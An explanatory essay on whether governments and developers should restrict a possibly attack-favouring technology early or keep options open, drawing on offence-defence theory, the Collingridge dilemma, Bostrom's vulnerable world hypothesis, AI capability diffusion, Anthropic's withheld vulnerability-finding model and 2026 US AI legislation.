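# Restricting early or keeping options open when a new technology may favour attackers

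## The choice and the uncertainty behind it

Some technologies help both attackers and defenders, and they often arrive before anyone can tell which side will gain more. Governments and developers can restrict such a technology early, by banning, capping or delaying it before they know its effects on attack and defence. Or they can keep their options open, by avoiding commitments that are hard to reverse while they build the knowledge and legal powers to act later. Scholars of international security, economists and lawyers have each studied parts of this problem, and much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence.

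In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The same discovery could help an intruder do damage or help OpenBSD's maintainers repair their code, which they have since done. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public and instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they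 could start repairs first.

Anthropic and about 50 partners found software flaws faster than maintainers patched them. Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* reported that they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had passed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. This was partly because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But several maintainers also told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic expects models of this kind to make software much safer eventually, but until then attackers may be able to exploit flaws in the weeks between discovery and repair.

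### The offence-defence balance

The uncertainty is about what is usually called the offence-defence balance, the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it, for given opponents, aims and technology. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it for the conquest of territory, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A technology favours offence if it makes attack cheaper relative to defence, and favours defence if it does the reverse.

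A hypothetical company spends £100,000 a year on protecting its network, with £20,000 going on finding flaws and £80,000 on fixing them. An intruder would have to spend £260,000 to find a flaw the company has missed and £40,000 to exploit it, or £300,000 in total. Attack costs three times as much as defence, so the company can hold off anyone with less than three times its security budget. Then a new tool makes finding flaws practically free for everyone, and the company's costs fall to £80,000 and the intruder's to £40,000. Both sides save money, but the ratio of attack cost to defence cost drops from 3 to 0.5, because most of the attacker's cost was in searching and most of the defender's was in repair. If a later tool cut the cost of repair to £10,000, the ratio would rise to 4 and the company would be safer than it was at the start.

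The same technology can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, expected this of automated tools for finding software flaws. While both sides can find only a few of the flaws in a program, more searching power mostly helps attackers, who find flaws that the defender has not yet patched. Once both sides can find nearly all of them, a defender who patches everything leaves attackers with nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not say how long attackers would keep the advantage, and they called AI's overall effect on the balance between attack and defence "highly uncertain".

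Much depends on how easily defenders can turn knowledge into protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing a discovery helps defenders more than attackers, and they find that software is a fairly favourable case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Defence is harder in other fields. A paper on how to make a new virus does little for defenders if nobody can produce a vaccine. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. The Glasswing figures raise some doubt about software too, because volunteers cannot write thousands of patches at once, even though each one may still take little work.

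Two limits of the concept matter for policy. First, the ratio leaves out how much damage a successful attack does, and an expensive attack that could kill millions may deserve more attention than a cheap one that defaces websites. Second, the ratio holds only for a particular contest, because a thief after customer records and a state trying to shut down a power grid face different costs. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, argued that scholars should give up looking for a single balance.

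### What a policy can narrow

Arguments about restriction tend to run together three different freedoms that a policy can reduce.

The most familiar restrictions limit developers' freedom to build, sell, publish or use the technology. Anthropic limited its own freedom when it held back Mythos Preview, and a government can limit everyone's by law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the US Senate that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe.

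A state can also limit its own use of a technology, alone or by treaty. Lynn-Jones cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, which tried and failed to limit or prohibit "offensive" weapons, and the defensive military doctrine that the Soviet Union proclaimed under Gorbachev to reduce tension with the West. Such limits bind a country's armed forces but may not cover its private laboratories. A government could also do the reverse and forbid firms to sell a hacking tool that its own intelligence service goes on using.

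Another consideration is the freedom of later governments to decide for themselves. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that relied on federal pre-emption, the power of a national law to override state laws on the same subject. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. It had a sunset clause, under which it would expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office defended part of the plan, saying that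 transparency and auditing standards belong at the federal level. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, had reported a similar push by Republicans the previous November.

These freedoms can conflict. Restricting developers can preserve the freedom of later governments, because a technology that has been withheld can still be released later. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and in October it opened a three-tier access programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models, including a later Mythos model. Similarly, in 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and released them in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Releasing an open-weight model cannot be undone, because the developer publishes its trained parameters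 ("weights") and anyone can copy, run and alter it. A government that later regrets the release can forbid further copying, but it cannot collect the existing copies.

Holding back a technology works only until someone else builds it. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version of GPT-2 during OpenAI's delay, partly to show that the delay was futile. Anthropic itself expected that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview.

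A ban on regulation leaves developers free and limits what later governments may do. If the June draft became law and a state legislature learned a year later of a danger in how firms train their models, the legislature could not pass a law aimed at model development. It would have to persuade Congress to act or wait for the sunset date. Congress could still change course, so the limit is partial, but it falls on the governments that Carson described as the backstop when Congress stalls.

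### Option value, irreversibility and lock-in

Economists use the term option value for the extra worth of a choice that lets one decide later with better information. A delay has option value only if new information emerges in the meantime and the person deciding can still act on it. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it could watch how quickly its partners repaired their software, and it planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable. If it had published the weights in April, Anthropic would have received much of the same information but could have done little with it. Economists have worked out formal conditions under which option value justifies holding back, and those conditions do not always hold.

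Option value matters most when one of the available steps is irreversible, meaning that it is impossible or very hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and so is a death. Most decisions are easier to reverse. A company that closes a laboratory can reopen it, though it may have lost its best staff.

Lock-in works more slowly. A rule, technology or practice is locked in when it persists because changing it has become too expensive or politically too hard. A country could physically give up the car, but its suburbs, jobs and tax revenue have grown up around driving. Rules can lock in too. Firms that have paid to comply may not want cheaper terms for newcomers, and an agency that exists to enforce a ban has reasons to defend it. People who want early restriction can therefore appeal to option value because they worry about irreversible harm, and so can people who want to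 wait, because they worry that a bad rule will never be repealed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

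People learn what a technology does largely by using it widely, but wide use also entrenches it. The think tank Demos Helsinki gives the internet as an example. The internet began as an American defence project, became a means of spreading information freely, and later gave hostile governments and others a channel for disinformation. Few people could have foreseen the disinformation at the start, and by the time it was obvious, much of public life depended on the internet.

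Some technologies have been controlled effectively, which the dilemma, taken literally, would make impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that knowledge and control are not always both lacking. A new factory process may be unfamiliar while the pollutants it emits are well understood. Nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to analyse, but a few competent operators run them and can build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s biologists paused some of the first experiments in recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, until they had assessed the risks, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson admits that a few of these successes may have been luck. He adds that regulation commonly lags and then catches up, and that this counts as success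 only if no sudden and irreversible damage happens during the lag.

Technologies that may help attackers look like the difficult cases on Parson's list. The harm depends on how people choose to use a general-purpose tool, so studying the tool reveals only part of it. Parson also names artificial intelligence as a weakly defined technology. The term covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at it may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Where waiting for better knowledge would risk serious harm, he recommends acting early, with controls that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect.

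Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost", and recommended options with low fixed costs where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling point out that a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units, but gives up economies of scale.

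### The possible responses

Governments have more than two responses to choose from. The table sets out seven, from the strictest towards developers to the most permissive.

| Response | What developers may do | What later governments may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing that the ban covers | They may lift it, unless it has locked in |
| Temporary halt | Nothing until a set date or review | They may extend the halt or let it end |
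| Cap on speed | Continue below a ceiling on pace or scale | They may raise or lower the ceiling |
| Conditional rule | Continue until a stated trigger occurs | They may amend the rule, but it takes effect without a fresh decision |
| Building capacity to act | Continue, perhaps with a duty to report | Anything, with better information and more staff |
| No action | Continue under existing law | Anything in principle, though the technology may have locked in |
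| Ban on regulating | Continue, with protection from new rules | Nothing that the ban covers, until it expires or the body that passed it repeals it |

The bottom two rows look the same to a developer at first, but they differ in how governments can respond to bad news. A government that has done nothing can pass a law the following month, while a state legislature under federal pre-emption cannot.

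Building capacity to act, the least familiar of the seven, means hiring technical staff, gathering information from developers and preparing legal powers while leaving most development alone. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make it the centre of their strategy for AI, in which the government avoids overregulation in the short term while preparing to regulate far more capable systems. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with two alternatives, leaving the industry to regulate itself with the help of voluntary standards and restricting the most advanced models until developers can show that the models are safe. Shortly before the House draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that built capacity modestly by setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

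In practice legislators combine these responses, and the House and Senate drafts would each restrict both AI developers and state governments. The House draft would override state laws and require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. The Senate draft would create a power to block models and would also override state AI laws.

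## The argument for restricting early

People who want governments to restrict a technology before anyone knows its effects can defend the policy with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology may favour attackers.
2. Once it has spread, nobody can recall it.
3. The worst harm it could do far exceeds the benefit that people lose through delay.
4. Governments can control it only before it spreads.
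5. Therefore governments should restrict it now, and relax the restriction later if it proves safe.

Almost any powerful technology may favour attackers, so supporters of early restriction need a way to pick out the few worth restricting. They usually start with how bad the worst case could be.

### An easy way to cause mass destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

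Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the idea. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, the students and lecturers forced out of the field would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the method anyway.

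The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

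A single technology could devastate civilisation if it were destructive enough relative to how easy it is to use. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions from one release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. A bomb that destroys one city could also devastate civilisation if anyone could make it, since hundreds of attackers would act without needing to coordinate. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to do such a thing and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The danger lasts until someone finds an affordable defence or the weapon becomes infeasible again.

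Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also worried about reasoning from very unlikely extremes, citing lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. The lack of a demonstrated trend is weak evidence against a sudden discovery like the glass-and-metal bomb, which no data series would have predicted. But without such a trend, a government needs some other reason to think that the technology it is considering is a black ball.

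Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that people can foresee a technology's danger when it comes from a defining feature of the technology. Before anybody had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions.

### How capabilities spread

AI capabilities spread even when nobody publishes or steals a model's weights, because training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two causes in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Performance depends largely on how much computing goes into training, and newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Better algorithms also need less computing for the same result. Training a program to classify images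 with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As f rises, people with less money can reach a performance that only the leaders could previously afford (the "access effect"), and the leaders get more for the same money (the "performance effect"). So the companies that spend most on computing will usually be the first to build a model with some dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen. Smaller companies, and eventually individuals, can build one later, by which time the leaders will have moved further ahead.

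Suppose a model that can design a dangerous virus costs $100 million to train this year, and the cost halves every year. A group with $1 million could train the same model in a little under seven years. In the meantime, governments could stockpile vaccines and tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Now suppose governments stop only the leading company, for two years, and the cost keeps falling at the same rate. The small group can still train the model in just under seven years, but the leader's model, which gives the first warning, arrives two years later. Society then has less than five years to prepare. A pause for the leader delays the small group only if it also slows progress in chips and algorithms, which it might, because leading companies do much of that research. Pilz and colleagues think a pause is likely to work only while few developers can build the dangerous model,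 and that a long pause may need global coordination and strict oversight of computing.

A leader's head start protects other people only if a stronger model can defend against a weaker one. It often can in software, by finding flaws before the weaker model can exploit them, but it may not in biology, where even a very capable model of proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Protection also depends on the size of the lead, which will be larger against a lone individual than against a rich authoritarian state. The lead shrinks if models reach a ceiling where extra spending barely improves them, though the leader could still run more copies. Pilz and colleagues add that the law has to let defenders act. An AI system that guards a sensitive network may need permission to make decisions without waiting for a person, and one that protects people from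 manipulation may have to monitor their private messages.

Restriction can backfire when a stronger model would help with defence, because defenders lose access to it as well. A ban on models like Mythos Preview, for example, would have kept it from Anthropic's partners. Pilz and colleagues would limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favours attackers, if nobody can control the model, or if the available defences are too invasive. They admit that governments cannot accurately predict when these conditions will hold, so they want the legal means to restrict a capability in place beforehand.

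### What delay costs

Weighing the worst harm against the benefits lost to delay is easiest when those benefits are small. Bostrom gives the example of enriching uranium with lasers, which could let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants. He would discourage this research because slightly cheaper nuclear power is too small a benefit to justify that risk. But he thinks halting technological development in general would be unrealistic, and would sacrifice so much that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

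Artificial intelligence and biotechnology have much larger benefits than laser enrichment, and delaying them harms people. If a new tool would lead to better drugs, some patients will die waiting for it. Bostrom concedes in a note that natural causes of harm, such as ageing, may outweigh technological ones for someone who cares a lot about people alive today. Sandberg reports a related argument that a safe superintelligent AI might help with the dangers of biotechnology and nanotechnology, so each year without one is another year of exposure to those dangers. He says AI safety researchers still debate whether this is correct.

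Restriction has a worst case too. To stop people from making the glass-and-metal bomb, a state would have to watch nearly everyone. Bostrom imagines a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. That harm could be as permanent as the harm from the technology, so it belongs in the comparison. Licensing a few large laboratories carries much less of this danger, so the case for early restriction is stronger when the rule can be narrow.

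### Whether control can wait

Bostrom doubts that a government could wait for clear evidence of danger and still have time to act. International agreements can take decades even when everyone accepts the danger. Both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The authorities would then have days or hours, which is far too little time to set up a system of control.

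But control does not always have to come before a technology spreads. Sandberg's review of past attempts to ban technologies finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, or answer to many regulators. Governments still limit the spread of nuclear weapons eighty years after the first one was built, because the materials are hard to get. If people could make a technology in a kitchen, an early ban might fail just as a late one would. Timing matters most for technologies that start in a few large facilities and later become cheap, such as the training of AI models.

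Even a successful ban may only postpone a technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. On this view, if a government refuses to fund one line of research, people will reach the capability later by another route, or general progress will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop, or if people could develop it but never do.

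Sandberg supports the conjecture with what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can release something into the world, the decision effectively falls to whichever actor is most mistaken. If 50 laboratories each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92%. He notes that none of the bans he examined was fully effective.

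Rivals may also refuse to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race among states to build the most capable AI. Developers often say similarly that somebody else will build the technology if they do not. Bostrom replies that scientists would be wasting their time if their work did not bring a discovery forward. Even a month's delay could help if the technology is dangerous until defences are ready. So stopping is not pointless, but a careful developer who stops may still hand the lead to a careless one. The problem of rivals is smaller for rules aimed at terrorists, because no government wants to arm them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to track advanced AI chips and keep them from terrorists and "small pariah states".

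If a ban only delays a technology, its value depends on what people do with the extra time. They might develop a vaccine, or learn that the technology is harmless and lift the ban. Delay will not be enough if attackers would keep the advantage however far technology advanced, so Bostrom gives bans a limited role and puts more weight on governments' ability to police individuals and enforce agreements among states. He suggests that governments could build these powers in advance and leave them mostly unused, which is closer to building capacity to act than to a ban. He accepts that having a surveillance system on standby would make oppression more likely.

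### Binding oneself to reassure rivals

A state may also want to give up options because its rivals fear what it could do with them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States seemed about to gain a large enough lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". A rival that expected this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage such a project through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. An extra option usually does its owner no harm, because the owner need not use it, but here the rival's fear makes the option dangerous to have.

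A promise the United States makes today may mean little once it is dominant, because it would then have far more to gain from breaking its word, and its leaders might have changed. Patell and Guest examine this problem with a simple model, in which V is what an aggressive state would gain by trampling its rival and m is the loss it attaches to its promise. If the state loses m only when it breaks the promise, it compares V − m with zero and keeps its word only if m is at least as large as V. A public pledge works this way, since breaking it damages the state's reputation, but it is probably too weak on its own because V could be enormous and a dominant state might care little what others think. If the state loses m whatever it does, either up front or in instalments, it compares V − m with −m. The loss is the same on both sides, so the state still gains by trampling its rival. An aggressive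 state would therefore accept the loss as readily as a peaceful one and wait for its chance.

Patell and Guest prefer costs that the state recovers if it behaves well. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Nobody knows how large such a deposit would have to be, and economic growth from powerful AI could make a sum that looks huge today seem trivial. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force.

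They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. Examples are AI systems that refuse to help with it and weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals who were sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to fear being trampled. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that there were no secret data centres or unrestricted weapons. A guarantee could also lock in badly chosen principles if each AI system passed it on to its successors.

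Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals are certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, no single measure the country could take soon would be credible. Several measures together might be credible, such as sustained diplomacy, respect for sovereignty written into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, and stronger powers for Congress over the use of force. Reassuring rivals is easier if they doubt that AI can bring such power, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent an attack. Most of these measures bind the government rather than private developers, but rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

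### Speeding up protection

Even if a ban only delays a technology, governments can still influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Sandberg thinks that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the Americas would have avoided massive epidemics. He extends the principle to technologies that make a dangerous one safer, such as locks on nuclear weapons, and to substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as clean energy. His clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which engineers began developing before those computers could break existing codes.

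Speeding up protective technologies has practical advantages over banning dangerous ones. Researchers welcome new funding but resist cuts to their field. Support from a single funder can be enough for a protective technology to succeed, whereas a ban can fail if one laboratory ignores it. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the protection acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and researchers are improving something that already exists. It is less promising for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are harder to judge. Experts can misjudge even specialised work. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it in developing the stealth bomber.

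Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a version of this idea called defensive acceleration, which has become popular among people who work on AI and biological risks. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct gives the case for it: governments find it hard to regulate the safety features of machines that make DNA, but a terrorist would struggle to start a pandemic if everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments. The essay then objects that a defence against one opponent can encourage another.

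The Course Correct describes three imaginary countries and compares what an attacker must spend with what the defender spends. The ratio is 3 when Countryland attacks Nationplace and 1/6 when Nationplace attacks Countryland. The product is 1/2, and a product below 1 means that both countries do better by attacking than by defending. Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raise the 1/6 to 1 and the product to 3, so both now prefer to defend. But a third country, Stateground, has a biological weapon that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would now contain the outbreak within Countryland. If the product for Stateground and Countryland falls to 1/50, the geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, and the region favours attack. The paper admits that nobody has settled how to combine such ratios.

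The example is contrived, but missile defence raises the same problem in real conflicts. A system that could stop every incoming missile would leave a rival unable to retaliate, and Hendrycks and colleagues list it among the breakthroughs that could tempt rivals to strike before it is ready. The criticism applies mainly to conflicts between states, since The Course Correct accepts that the defender is clear when the attacker is a lone terrorist. The paper recommends more effort on alliances and other diplomacy, and suggests that Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground. Medical defences can cause the same fear as walls, because a country that has vaccinated its own population has less reason not to release the disease. It could reduce that fear by sharing the vaccine with its rivals.

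## The argument for keeping options open

A government that thinks it is too early to restrict a technology can still prepare to restrict it later. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, call their version of this policy "radical optionality" and base it on four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, which they define as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what risks it will create or how best to handle them. The third is that it will have military and civilian uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

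The strategy depends most on how long preparation takes. If a government could hire experts and write competent rules within a month, it could wait for clear evidence of danger and lose little. Winter and Bullock think preparation would take longer, because specialists are scarce and secure testing takes years to set up. They add that institutions tend to notice fast growth late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

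Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" because they want governments to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparing. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they think the other 5% justifies it many times over.

### Neither the market nor strict early rules

Some libertarian writers, such as Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing laws and otherwise let AI companies regulate themselves. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power kept out clean energy and probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as many experts predict, governments will intervene regardless of what libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate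 harshly and badly. So AI companies also have an interest in a competent regulator.

Companies could instead agree on safety standards among themselves, and Winter and Bullock accept that these might be better than anything a government would write. But an industry group cannot force a company to comply when billions of dollars are at stake. This matters more for a technology that favours attackers, because it may take only one careless company to release a dangerous tool. The best-known proposals for private regulation of AI also rely on a capable public office to license the private regulators.

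Winter and Bullock also reject strict early rules, such as a law against AI research or licensing that allows only systems already proven safe. Supporters of such rules sometimes argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to regulate it in advance. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

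Nobody can calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so the argument for keeping options open relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This is weak support when the worry is a rare catastrophe. If Bostrom is right that some invention could destroy the civilisation that makes it, the record of new technologies would still be good right up to that invention.

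Winter and Bullock also use the size of the stakes to justify nearly unlimited spending, although they reject the same argument for restriction. The two cases differ because a wasted budget is a limited loss, whereas a ban could deprive people of benefits as large as the harm it was meant to prevent. But this difference supports their position only for measures whose main cost is money.

### What each measure makes possible

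Most of the proposed measures give governments information. Reporting requirements make developers tell a government office things such as their safety test results, while transparency requirements make them publish less sensitive material. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A regulator that had read such reports for several years could write a later rule covering only the models or practices causing trouble. Winter and Bullock would then add audits to check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

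A company may leave its worst problems out of its reports, so Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who reveal them. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. But releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who told the government about such a plan might have had no protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in a 2024 open letter. California has since extended protection to disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only for employees whose job is to deal with those risks. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports to the government of "substantial and specific" dangers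 even where nobody had broken a law. A warning from inside a company could let the government investigate or intervene before an irreversible release.

Testing makes conditional rules possible. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A government that has never tested models would have to take the developer's word on whether a model has reached that point. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider remit. They would also subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June that would put the office into law.

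None of this helps much if someone has already stolen the model's weights, because neither the developer nor a government can then restrict access to it. Winter and Bullock therefore want the US government to write detailed security standards for AI laboratories. The standards would be voluntary, but the government could make them a condition of its grants and contracts, as the Department of Defense already does with cybersecurity. For a technology that favours attackers, this is probably their most valuable proposal, because it keeps restriction possible while governments decide what to do.

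A government needs experts to write rules and enforce them, so hiring affects every later response. In the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will produce rules that its regulators lack the expertise to enforce. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more specialists than they currently need, and suggest a reserve corps of industry experts the US government could call on in an emergency.

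Supporters of keeping options open also want laws that regulators can adjust. Many AI laws cover only the most advanced models and identify them by the amount of computing used to train them. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold gain the abilities that worried legislators. An agency that may update the definition can extend an existing rule to newly dangerous models without waiting for a new law. That wait could be long, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

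The same slowness led Winter and Bullock to oppose a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, since Congress might neither repeal it nor replace the state laws with federal ones. They also propose channels for companies, agencies and allied governments to share information about dangerous models, so that these groups could respond together in an emergency. Companies may worry that sharing would break competition law, so governments could state which exchanges they allow.

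### Refraining from new rules

Other writers use option value to argue for doing much less. In *The Value of Waiting*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right to make an investment later without any duty to make it. For example, a mining company that leases land can wait to see whether the price of copper rises before it pays to dig. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar choice, so a new rule should be good enough to make up for the option value they lose by adopting it.

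Rinehart thinks governments can wait because they already have many powers. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He wants the federal government, rather than the states, to deal with speculative risks, and says for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

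Rinehart, Winter and Bullock agree that rigid early rules are a mistake, but they disagree about whether governments already have the option to act later. Rinehart treats that option as something regulators already have and can lose by acting too soon. Winter and Bullock think governments have to pay for it now, as a mining company pays for a lease.

A simple example shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose a technology has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do £10 billion of harm. A rule would prevent all of the harm but cost £3 billion in lost benefits. Regulating now prevents £2 billion of harm on average but costs £3 billion, so it leaves society £1 billion worse off than never regulating. If the government waits until it knows, and regulates only a dangerous technology, society gains £7 billion one time in five, or £1.4 billion on average, provided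 the government always acts in time. If it has only a 30% chance of doing so, waiting is worth £420 million. If better staff and information raise the chance to 80%, waiting is worth £1.12 billion, so the government should be willing to pay up to £700 million for them.

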